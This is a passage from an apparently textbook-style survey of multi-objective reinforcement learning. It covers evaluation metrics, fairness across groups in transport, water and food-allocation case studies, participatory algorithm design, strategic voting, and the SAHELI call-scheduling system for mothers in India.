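The *epsilon indicator* measures how far the set falls short of the true Pareto front. It is the smallest ε such that, for every policy on the front, some policy in the set is at most ε worse on each objective. If the front consists of the original three policies, the extreme and the compromise, the original set has an ε of 11, because its best match for (20, 0.5) is (9, 1). The indicator is closely related to *maximum utility loss*, the most that any assumed user loses by having to choose from the set *S* instead of the full front *S*\*:

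$$\text{MUL}(S)=\max_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi\in S^*}u\big(\mathbf{V}(\pi)\big)-\max_{\pi\in S}u\big(\mathbf{V}(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

If every utility function *u* is a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1, this loss can't exceed ε. The indicator therefore gives a useful guarantee for the user with the most unusual tastes. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) objects that the indicator is very pessimistic, since one missing policy can ruin the score of an otherwise perfect set. The paper also reports the average shortfall over all policies on the front, which is 2.3 in this example. Both versions require the true front, which researchers rarely know outside test problems.

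The expected utility metric replaces the worst-off user with an average one:

$$\text{EUM}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi\in S}u\big(\mathbf{V}(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over an assumed distribution of utility functions, which are usually weighted sums. In the table, every split of the weight between the two groups is equally likely.

| Set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (0, −5) | Sparsity | ε | Expected utility |
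|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 32 | 77 | 10 | 11 | 6.0 |
| With the extreme | 37.5 | 137.5 | 47.1 | 0.5 | 10.8 |
| With the compromise | 32.25 | 77.25 | 6.3 | 11 | 6.0 |

Sparsity is the only metric that improves when the compromise joins the set, and it improves because the compromise fills a gap, regardless of whether the compromise is fair. Expected utility doesn't change because the compromise has the same total, 10, as each of the original three policies, so no weighted sum ranks it strictly first.

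All of these metrics also assume the return vectors are accurate. Hayes and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm's own estimates can be noisy or biased, and recommend rerunning every policy before anyone chooses one.

### A favourite for each group or one policy for all

Under the expected utility metric, each user can pick a different policy. If the users are the three groups around the dam, in equal numbers, then A picks P4 and gets 10, B picks P1 and gets 8, and C picks P3 and gets 5, so the set scores 7.67. But the dam can run only one policy at a time, and the highest average from any one of the four is 6, from P1.

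The metric averages each user's maximum, whereas people who share a policy need the maximum of an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi\in S}u\big(\mathbf{V}(\pi)\big)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in S}\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[u\big(\mathbf{V}(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The two sides are equal only if one policy is a favourite of every user. For the dam, the difference of 1.67 is what the groups lose on average by having to share one policy. Hayes and colleagues recommend the metric for cases where different users will use different policies, and it works well for a writing assistant. For a reservoir or a national system, where everyone must share one policy, it overstates how well the set can serve the people affected.

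It also undervalues compromises. If the algorithm had missed P2, the set would still score 7.67, because P2 is no group's first choice. But P2 wins under the Nash rule and is the only policy left after each group vetoes the one it likes least. Using many different weightings hardly helps, because P2 comes first for fewer than 5% of them if every way of dividing the weight among A, B and C is equally likely. To evaluate a shared set, one could instead apply the rule the groups intend to use and score the policy it selects. Under the Nash rule, losing P2 would lower that score from 144 to 125.

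Choosing the assumed distribution also means choosing how much weight each group gets. With equal numbers of users from each group, a set containing P1 and P4 scores 6.67 and one containing P1 and P3 scores 7.33. If 60% of the users are from A, 25% from B and 15% from C, the first set scores higher, 8.30 to 8.15, even though its best policy for C scores only 2.

Researchers often make this decision for technical reasons. *One Policy, Many Styles* tests its robot controller on weights from the distribution it used in training, a Dirichlet with a parameter of 0.5. With two objectives, 41% of draws from this distribution put more than 90% of the weight on one objective, compared with 20% if all weightings are equally likely. That is reasonable for a robot whose user may want pure speed or pure economy. But if the objectives belong to different groups, it means testing the set mainly on people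 who care about only one group.

### Transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam

*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms on a problem in which each objective belongs to a group of residents. A policy draws one new transport line by moving from cell to cell across a map of the city, with 20 moves in Xi'an, China, and 10 in Amsterdam. The researchers sorted the cells by average house price into between 2 and 10 groups of equal size. Each group's reward is the share of its travel demand that the line satisfies. The researchers had a month of movement data from 25 million mobile phones for Xi'an, but had to estimate demand in Amsterdam with a general formula for how people move around cities.

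One of the algorithms was the *Pareto conditioned network* of Reymond and colleagues. This network takes a request as an extra input: the returns it should achieve and the number of steps it has left. Training works as follows:

1. Let the network act at random for a few runs, and record them.
2. For every step of every run, write down the returns from that step to the end and the number of steps left. Treat the action taken as the correct response to a request for exactly those returns.
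3. Train the network to give these responses.
4. Take the returns of a run that no other run dominates, raise them slightly, and request them from the network.
5. Record the new runs, discard records that are far from the front or crowded together, and repeat from step 2.

With this method, even a poor run supplies correct examples, because its actions did lead to the returns it got. The difficulty, as at Lake Como, is that the Pareto front grows quickly as objectives are added.

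Michailidis and colleagues therefore designed the *Lorenz conditioned network*, which uses Lorenz dominance instead of Pareto dominance to decide which runs to imitate. Lorenz dominance can still keep a very unequal run with a high total, such as (8, 0), so two variants compare all runs with a single target. The *redistribution* variant takes the run with the highest total and divides that total evenly, so (8, 0) becomes a target of (4, 4). The other variant's target is the average of the runs that no other run Lorenz-dominates.

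The researchers scored the results on hypervolume, expected utility and *Sen welfare*, which is the total return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The table shows the normalised results for Xi'an, averaged over five training runs. Each cell lists the Pareto network first and the standard Lorenz network second.

| Groups | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sen welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
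| 2 | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.87, 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.83, 0.54 | 0.94, 0.79 | 0.67, 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.56, 0.67 | 0.83, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.07, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.74 | 0.46, 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.00, 0.46 | 0.27, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.81 |

The Lorenz network's lead on Sen welfare is unsurprising, because Sen welfare is a generalised Gini function and so always favours one policy over any policy that the first Lorenz-dominates. Michailidis and colleagues also say they designed the network to maximise Sen welfare.

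The Lorenz network's lead on hypervolume with many groups is better evidence, because the Pareto network is designed for the broad coverage that hypervolume measures. The lead probably comes from the size of the sets. The Pareto network's set grew from fewer than 10 policies with two or three groups to more than 60 with ten, while the Lorenz network's stayed below 10. A narrower target was apparently easier to learn within each algorithm's 30,000 training steps. A council would also find it easier to discuss eight transport lines than sixty.

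Which algorithm looks best still depends on the metric. With ten groups in Xi'an, the redistribution variant scored 0.92 on expected utility, compared with 0.38 for the standard Lorenz network. But it scored lower on hypervolume (0.19 against 0.46) and on Sen welfare (0.56 against 0.81).

In Amsterdam, the Lorenz network again had the highest Sen welfare for every number of groups, but the Pareto network had the highest expected utility with up to seven groups. With five or more groups, every algorithm had a hypervolume of 0.00, probably because a line with only ten moves can't reach every group. A policy that leaves one group at the reference point covers no volume, however well it serves the others. So hypervolume couldn't distinguish the algorithms in the cases where leaving groups out was hardest to avoid.

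None of the three metrics shows which residents a line misses. They treat all groups alike, so a line that bypasses the cheapest neighbourhoods can score the same as one that bypasses the most expensive. A city that wants to improve transport for poorer residents would need the results for each group.

### What 68% means for three countries on the Nile

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* tested three learning algorithms on a simulation of the Nile. Each month for 20 years, a policy decides how much water to release from four dams: the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Roseires, Sennar and the High Aswan Dam. Two of the four objectives are for Egypt, to reduce its irrigation deficit and to keep the water at Aswan high enough to generate power. The other two are to reduce Sudan's irrigation deficit and to increase Ethiopia's hydropower. The paper compared the algorithms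 with evolutionary direct policy search, the specialised method that other researchers used at Lake Como.

| Method | Hypervolume | Policies | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary direct policy search | 100% | 327 | 3.95 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 | 150.64 |
| Pareto conditioned network | 10% | 51 | 7.75 |
| CapQL | 1% | 9 | 7.72 |

The paper's text also puts CapQL at 10–11%, but the raw hypervolumes in its table give 1%. CapQL has the second-best sparsity and by far the worst hypervolume, because its few policies are clustered in a small region. GPI-LS covers a much wider range of trade-offs and has the worst sparsity.

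The specialised method clearly outperformed the learning algorithms, but the comparison may have been uneven. The specialised method had 20,000 evaluations, while each learning algorithm had 200,000 monthly steps. If an evaluation is one 20-year simulation, the specialised method used 24 times as many simulated months. However, the researchers chose both limits based on when the methods seemed to stop improving, so more training might not have closed the gap.

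The 68% hypervolume could reflect a small loss for all three countries or a larger loss for Ethiopia alone. It would result if GPI-LS's policies all had returns about 9% lower than the specialised method's on every objective, measured from the reference point, since 0.91 to the fourth power is about 0.68. It would also result if only Ethiopia's hydropower were lower, by 32%.

Hypervolume also gives more influence to countries with more objectives. Raising both of Egypt's returns by 10% in every policy would increase the hypervolume by 21%, while the same improvement for Ethiopia would increase it by only 10%. Expected utility has a similar bias. If the evaluator spreads the weights evenly over the four objectives, Egypt gets half of the total weight on average.

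The paper does plot every policy's normalised result on all four objectives, which is more informative than the scores. Such plots can reveal a neglected objective. In *BEAVER*, Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025) tested heating and cooling controllers that balance comfort against energy costs. Hypervolume and expected utility were stable across most of the simulated buildings, but a plot showed that the controllers did relatively poorly on comfort. Scores also depended on the test conditions. A controller trained in a warm marine climate had a hypervolume about 15% lower when tested in a warm, humid one. Negotiators for the Nile would similarly need to know each country's results in dry decades as well as average ones.

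### Networks that ignore part of the preference range

When one network represents the whole policy set, users enter their weights and get the policy it produces. The usual expected utility metric scores each user on the best policy in the set for them, even if the network gives them a different one. Suppose the dam's network mixes up its inputs and gives P3 to A, P4 to B and P1 to C. Every group's favourite is still in the set, so the network scores 7.67, although the groups actually average 3. *One Policy, Many Styles* avoids this error by averaging the utility each user gets from the policy produced for their own weights.

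De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the usual metrics can detect a network that completely ignores its users' preferences. They trained agents on three computer games with three objectives each. One agent took preference weights as input, while another had a single fixed reward and could not receive weights.

| Game | Hypervolume, fixed | Hypervolume, adjustable | Expected utility, fixed | Expected utility, adjustable |
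|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.68 | 5.82 |

The fixed agent scored higher on both metrics in two of the three games because it played them better. Users may well prefer a strong fixed agent to a weak adjustable one. But someone who reads only the scores would not know that the fixed agent ignores users' preferences.

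The researchers also propose entering 30 different weightings and checking, for each objective, whether its return rises as its weight rises. A rank correlation of 1 means the two always rise together. In Tetris, the adjustable agent's correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so users who gave it more weight generally got less of it. Reporting the correlations separately matters because another objective in Snake had a correlation of 0.96, and an average would have hidden the problem.

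A network can also respond well to some users and badly to others. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GraphAllocBench*, a set of test problems about allocating a city's resources, that hypervolume counts only a network's best results. If a network answers ten requests with three good policies and seven that those three dominate, its hypervolume is the same as if it had produced only the three. They therefore also report the share of results that no other result dominates, which is 30% in this case.

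In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) traced one such failure to a common way of reusing training data. After each run, the method replaces the preference weights given to the network with weights that match what it achieved. For example, if a hopping robot that should balance speed against energy use falls over after a few steps, the method records the result as if someone had wanted that trade-off. After many such runs, the network has learned about only the few trade-offs it happened to reach.

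The standard version of this method also sets negative returns to zero before turning them into weights, so a run with returns of 3 for speed and −2 for energy use gets a weight of 1 on speed and 0 on energy. In a dam controller with positive rewards for electricity and negative ones for floods, the relabelled records would put all the weight on electricity. The network would never learn from those records to prioritize protecting households on the shore from floods.

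Bonin and colleagues corrected this error and then tested the method on 36 combinations of four algorithms and nine simulated control tasks. Relabelling made the results worse in 19 combinations and better in one. They counted a weighting as abandoned if its utility fell below 90% of what the same algorithm achieved without relabelling. In the 19 combinations that got worse, an average of 69% of the possible weightings were abandoned. The number of distinct trade-offs a network offered was a much poorer measure of the damage. In one combination, the network still offered a variety of trade-offs but had become worse for every weighting.

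A simple remedy is to mix the requested weights with the achieved ones, three parts to one, instead of replacing them. This reduced the abandoned share from 69% to 6% and restored 16 of the 19 combinations to their original performance. Most of the tests used simulated robots with two or three objectives, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a reservoir controller would fail in this way.

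This failure is also not inevitable when one network serves many preferences. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that, for one family of non-linear utility functions and a finite number of states, each preference has its own best return vector, which changes gradually as the preference changes. A network that gives people with clearly different preferences the same policy may therefore be missing something it could have learned. An evaluator can check this by entering each group's weights and comparing the resulting policy with the best one known for that group.

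## Choosing one policy with the people affected

A policy set may contain hundreds of policies, but a dam can follow only one at a time. The groups around the lake can influence the choice by stating their preferences, voting, or refusing a proposal. Their influence also depends on who draws up the shortlist and what it shows them.

### Asking before or during training

The simplest method is to ask people how much weight they give each objective, train one policy for those weights and use it. This requires training only one policy, but few people can say how much a flood day should count against a tonne of maize. In their survey of decision-support methods, *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they face a choice. They therefore expect most people to choose after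 seeing the set of policies, or to answer questions while the computer is still searching.

A program can infer a person's weights from a few comparisons. In the earlier traffic example, setting 1 is two minutes slower than setting 2 and two points safer, so anyone who prefers it must give delay less than half of the weight. The program might then offer a pair in which one option is three minutes slower and one point safer. Choosing the safer option puts the weight on delay below a quarter, and choosing the faster one puts it between a quarter and a half. If every question halves the range, seven answers narrow the weight to within one percentage point. But a single careless answer can rule out the true weight, so a practical method must allow for mistakes.

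*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning from such answers can lead to Pareto-optimal policies. The proof assumes that the answers are transitive: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The paper acknowledges that answers may not be transitive in practice. A council's majority votes can be intransitive even if every member's preferences are transitive, as the cycle over P1, P2 and P4 showed.

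Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis, lets the user steer the training itself:

1. The algorithm trains a group of policies for a while and shows the user those that no other policy dominates.
2. The user picks a favourite.
3. The algorithm narrows its search to policies that would improve on that favourite.
4. The user picks again, and can return to an older policy outside the current search area.

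Zeng tested the method with formulas in place of people. It found a preferred policy faster than a non-interactive method when the preferences strongly favoured one objective, but it sometimes got stuck near a mediocre policy. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026) also used artificial teachers. Some were short-sighted or error-prone, but the method still learned policies that balanced efficiency and equity. These experiments show that algorithms can use preferences, but they didn't test whether people can supply them.

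Steering also gives power to whoever answers first. If A picks for everyone in the early rounds, the search concentrates on policies that suit A, and the computer may never train a policy that suits C.

### What the shortlist leaves out

Choosing after training avoids that problem but can overwhelm people. Osika and colleagues say that a problem with five objectives can produce hundreds of policies. A common plot gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each policy as a line across all the axes. The lines are tangled even for a simplified Nile problem with four objectives. The survey also cites an experiment that found a limit on how many dimensions people can consider at once.

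Someone therefore has to shorten the list. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group policies by what they do as well as by what they score. They run each policy 50 times and look for the moments when its choice of action matters most:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. The five states with the highest *I* represent the policy's behaviour. An algorithm then looks for groups of policies with both similar returns and similar behaviour. For decision-makers without technical training, the researchers suggest showing one typical policy from each group, with short videos of its key moments.

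Grouping 12 motorway-driving policies by returns gave very different results from grouping them by behaviour. For example, three fast policies had similar returns, but two overtook readily while the third stayed far behind the car in front. One weakness is that *I* depends on the rewards. If no objective covers the river below a dam, the video may never show the river running dry.

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for policies that have similar returns but behave differently. In one test, a submarine can collect treasure on either side of its starting point, and policies with nearly the same returns send it in opposite directions, which would matter a great deal if one side were hostile territory. The researchers scored how well closeness in returns matched closeness in behaviour, with 1 as a perfect match. The submarine test scored about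 0.5 and a hopping robot about 0.95. Even so, one of the robot's policies lunged forward while its neighbour on the front stayed upright, so a good overall score doesn't rule out misleading pairs. The method flags such pairs, but people must judge whether the difference matters. For example, two policies for managing a lake could cause the same number of flood days, one in winter and the other in the middle of the tourist season.

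Which policies an analyst picks as typical can also decide a vote. Suppose the analyst groups the dam policies by their scores, P1 with P4 and P2 with P3, and shows the council one from each group. Neither policy in a pair is more typical than the other.

| Shortlist | Majority choice | Score for C |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | P1 | 1 |
| P1 and P3 | P1 | 1 |
| P4 and P2 | P2 | 4 |
| P4 and P3 | P3 | 5 |

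All four shortlists follow the same method, and the groups vote honestly each time. An automatic method, such as the p-mean portfolio, makes the choice of shortlist less arbitrary, but someone still chooses the criterion. Publishing the rejected policies with every group's scores would at least let C object.

### Do people understand what they are choosing?

People don't always prefer the explanation that informs them best. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, participants found written explanations of a policy easier to use, but predicted its behaviour better from a decision tree. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested a new way to summarise how several agents coordinate. It helped people answer questions correctly, but they rated it only slightly higher than the usual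 flowcharts. Asking residents whether they liked a presentation is therefore a poor test of whether they understood it. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses a better design, in which people say which summary they prefer and also match a summary to the right agent.

These studies test whether people understand how an agent behaves. There is much less evidence about the different task of weighing one group's irrigation against another's flooded cellars. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are or what support they need, and most of the tools they surveyed were for experts. They did not test their own grouping method with users, and they call such a study a critical next step.

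### A food charity and its 23 models

The most detailed field case is a project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens offer it surplus food, its staff choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. The staff had been sending 70% of the donations to 20% of the recipient organisations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved to design an algorithm for these decisions, and report the work in *WeBuildAI*.

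The project had 23 participants (counting a couple who took part together as one), and 15 of them completed all the individual sessions. Each participant first answered 40–50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since their last donation. A computer used the answers to fit a weighted sum of the factors. Most participants then wrote a scoring rule by hand, and 13 answered another 50–100 questions to update the fitted model. The 15 who completed all the sessions then compared their two models and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose the handwritten rule.

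For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member sees the top twelve and makes the final decision.

All but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. Each proposed a split, and the researchers used the average:

| Group | Participants | Votes out of 100 | Votes per participant |
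|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One staff member therefore had as much influence as about five recipient organisations. Participants justified this by saying that staff knew the whole operation. Even the donors gave their own group little weight. The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that staff from the recipient organisations spoke for these clients because they usually know nothing about the delivery process and the charity had no contact details for them.

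### Who would have received the food

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation based on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018, without using it to deliver any food.

| Measure | Staff's decisions | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
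| Gini coefficient | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Median local poverty rate, per donation | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven (miles) | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poor areas and slightly shortened the drives. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.32, but would not have favoured poor areas.

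It is less clear how much of the gain came from participation. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the old imbalance to staff choosing organisations they remembered from recent donations. Any program that checked all 380 organisations could have corrected that. A fairer comparison would be with an algorithm built from the three staff models alone.

### How consistent were the participants?

The project also provides rare evidence on whether people choose consistently. Fourteen participants answered 50 new questions, and Lee and colleagues compared the answers with the predictions of each person's two models. The fitted models predicted 83% of the answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. The fitted models' accuracy for individuals ranged from 56%, barely better than guessing, to 94%.

 

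The way of asking also changed what people appeared to want. One staff member favoured income and poverty when she wrote a scoring rule, but favoured travel time when she compared imaginary organisations, because she was then thinking of daily operations. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons. One recipient kept his handwritten rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%, because he thought that policy should follow principles instead of case-by-case reactions. Accuracy alone therefore can't settle which model represents a person, and it helps to let people inspect the result. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* takes a similar approach to learned policies by describing each one with a few features and showing users what the program has inferred about their preferences.

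### Who can refuse

Voting lets a majority impose a policy on the rest, while bargaining lets any group refuse, in which case a fallback applies. The groups first establish the fallback, then drop every policy that some group likes less than the fallback, and negotiate over the remaining policies.

If the dam currently follows P4, no alternative is acceptable to everyone, because A scores 10 under P4 and less under every other policy. The same is true if the fallback is P1, P2 or P3, because all four policies are Pareto-efficient and switching between them always hurts someone. If everyone can refuse a change, the operator's current policy therefore stays in place. Agreement becomes possible if the fallback is bad for everyone, such as a closed dam, or if the winners can compensate the losers. Before negotiating, C should therefore ask what happens if the talks fail.

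### When exaggerating pays

So far, the groups have reported their scores honestly, but if the council adds up the reported scores, a group can gain by misreporting. With honest reports, P1 wins with 18 points, and C's score is 1. If C instead reports 10 for P3 and 0 for everything else, the totals for P1 to P4 become 17, 12, 20 and 13. P3 wins, and C's true score rises to 5, while A's falls from 9 to 5 and B's from 8 to 5.

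The others can do the same. If A reports 10 for both P1 and P4, B reports 10 for P1, and each reports 0 for every other policy, P1 wins again with 20 points. C is back at 1, and the reports no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

Rankings don't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Under the Borda count, honest rankings leave P1 and P2 tied at 5 points. If C falsely ranks P2 first, P2 wins 6 points to 5. In the food project, a large food bank could have gained by training its model to favour large organisations.

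The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows how general the problem is. If at least three options can win, any rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance either rewards a false ranking in some situation or lets one voter always decide. Rules that resist false reports, called *strategyproof* rules, therefore have to give something up:

- *Drawing a group at random* and adopting its favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. But it never selects the compromise P2, and it leaves C with a score of 1 or 2 two times out of three.
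- *Taking the median* works when the options lie on a line and each group likes them less the further they are from its favourite. Suppose A wants the lake at 1.0 metres, B at 0.6 and C at 0.2. The mean is 0.6, and C could lower it to 0.2 by asking for −1.0. The median stays at 0.6 whatever lower level C asks for. However, it also stays there if 0.6 metres would ruin C.

Similar limits apply to models that learn from pooled comparisons. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove that when *k* people supply comparisons, any strategyproof method does *k* times worse than the best policy in the worst case. They propose a method based on medians that is only approximately strategyproof. The policy it learns approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, if the comparisons cover the relevant policies well.

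### Fair procedure or cover for a decision already made

The main argument for involving people is that they accept losses more readily from a process they trust. In the food project, all the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer, and one called the result "the most fair that you could get". Eight came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had seen how hard the decisions were. Participation also led staff to question their assumption that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. The volunteers' models ranged from one that gave most of the weight to travel time to one that gave the recipients' needs equal weight.

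One objection to participation is that it can legitimise a choice someone has already made. In Lee and colleagues' study, the charity wanted an algorithm before the sessions began, and the researchers selected the factors, although they drew them from earlier interviews with the people involved. When asked about alternatives to the Borda count, one participant replied, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". Another judged the algorithm fair because he had come to trust the researchers. The participants were also volunteers, and all but one were white, so their approval is weak evidence that the clients would have approved.

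*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that collective decisions should start earlier, with whether to build a system at all, and continue through the choice of data, labels and training objectives. It also proposes that the weight given to each group be decided democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers. This answers much of the objection, but the framework is theoretical and untested, and someone would still have to choose the council.

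A practical test is whether the participants could have changed the outcome. In the food project they could change a lot because the algorithm consisted of their models and the group weights came from their proposals. They had less power over whether to use an algorithm, and the staff kept the final say on each donation. For the dam, a vote between P1 and P3 would largely fail this test if an engineer had already removed P2.

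Greater trust is an unreliable sign that participation worked. One volunteer in the food project saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair because the groups had built it together, but she trusted the charity less. The process had shown her a real disagreement. A less open process could have hidden it and left her more satisfied.

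## Checking a deployed policy group by group

People can trust the process that produced a policy and still do badly under it, so someone has to check how each group fares once the policy is in use. A good case study is a system that decides which mothers in India get a phone call from a health worker, because researchers have tested it in several field trials and compared who gets called across income and education levels.

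The charity ARMMAN runs mMitra, a programme that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of them live below the international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the women to encourage them and to fix practical problems, such as messages that arrive at a bad time of day. They can make only 1,000 calls a week, while 200,000 women are enrolled at any one time, according to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025). Since April 2022, a learned policy called SAHELI has chosen whom to call. It has served more than 350,000 mothers, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the five-year project behind it.

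### How the policy chooses whom to call

SAHELI treats the programme as a *restless multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with many machines and few coins has to decide which ones to play. Here each woman is an arm, and calling her is playing that arm. The arms are restless because women start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them.

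A woman counts as *engaged* in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Four probabilities describe her behaviour. Each is the chance that she is engaged next week, given whether she is engaged now and whether she receives a call. The policy earns a reward of 1 for each engaged woman each week, and its objective is to maximise the total within the limit on calls.

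Finding the best schedule for thousands of women at once would take far too much computation, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that Peter Whittle published in 1988. Suppose the planner received a payment for each week it didn't call a particular woman. The larger the payment, the less worthwhile it would be to call her. Her *Whittle index* is the payment at which calling and not calling are equally good. Each week, the policy calls the women with the highest indices.

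In the simplest case, calls help only women who have stopped listening. The index of such a woman is then

$$W=\frac{\gamma\,(q_1-q_0)}{1-\gamma\,(h-q_0)}$$

Here *q*₀ is her chance of listening again next week without a call, *q*₁ is her chance with one, *h* is her chance of continuing to listen once she has started, and γ is the discount factor. The top line is the immediate effect of the call, and the bottom line accounts for the weeks after that. The table shows three invented women, with *h* and γ both set to 0.9.

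| Woman | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 40% | 0.96 |
| Y | 50% | 80% | 0.42 |
| Z | 5% | 10% | 0.19 |

A call raises X's and Y's chances of listening again by 30 percentage points each, but Y would probably start again without one, so X has the higher index. Z is the least likely to start again without a call, but she ranks last because a call barely raises her chances. Maximising total engagement favours the women who respond most to a call, who may not be those in most need.

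Missing a call is no loss to Z if the policy correctly estimates that the call would change nothing, but the policy has little information about any new mother. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues built the first version from the records of 4,238 past participants. They grouped these women into 40 clusters by listening pattern, then predicted a new woman's cluster from registration details such as her age, education, income and whose phone she uses. Women in the same cluster and state all have the same index. A woman who would respond well to a call can therefore miss out because women with similar details didn't respond well.

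### Did the calls keep women listening?

In 2021, Mate and colleagues tested the policy on 23,003 women, randomly divided into three groups. In one group, the policy chose about 225 women a week for a call. In another, health workers called the same number in order of enrolment. The last group received no extra calls, although women in any group could still ask for one. Each week for seven weeks, the researchers counted how many fewer women were listening than at the start, then added up these counts to get the total *engagement drops*. The table compares the results with those of two later studies.

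| Study | How women were chosen | Reduction in engagement drops, compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, about 7,668 women per group | Order of enrolment | 5.2% |
| First trial | Restless bandit | 32.0% |
| Deployment, 5,000 women per group | Restless bandit | 30.5% |
| Later trial, 3,000 women per group | Restless bandit | 10% |
| Later trial | Restless bandit with decision-focused learning | 31% |

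In the first trial, the policy also led to 28.3% fewer drops than calling in order of enrolment. The evidence for that comparison (p = 0.098) is weaker than for the comparison with no calls (p = 0.044). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the policy had no effect.

The percentages look impressive partly because they are measured against the decline. In absolute terms, about 1,575 calls prevented 622 of 1,944 drops, or roughly 0.4 extra weeks of listening per call by the end of the trial.

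In the first week, the policy also called women from only four clusters, all with a high predicted chance of success, while calling in order of enrolment reached 20 clusters. All the women the policy called that week had stopped listening, and 31% of them were engaged by week seven, compared with 14% of the women called in order of enrolment.

The last row of the table refers to *decision-focused learning*, a different way to learn the four probabilities. The standard method makes the predictions as accurate as possible and then computes the indices. Decision-focused learning adjusts the predictions so that the resulting calls would have produced the most engagement in past data, even if some predictions become less accurate. It clearly did better in the later trial, but a similar standard method achieved 32% in the first trial and only 10% in the later one. Such a large difference suggests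 that these totals are noisy.

### From listening to health

More listening is only useful if it helps mothers and babies. Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, ran a trial with 60,464 women and later surveyed some of those at high risk, meaning women with little schooling, a low family income or no phone of their own. Among women who answered the survey, those called under the policy listened to 7.4 more seconds of each message (95% confidence interval about 4 to 11 seconds). Their survey answers were slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Of the women called, the comparison of answers included only those whose listening had risen relative to others', which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

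A follow-up trial enrolled 34,453 women in three cohorts and included 23 questions. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) highlights three results from the first two cohorts.

| Answer | Without a call | With a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
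| Baby weighed at least 2.5 kg at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

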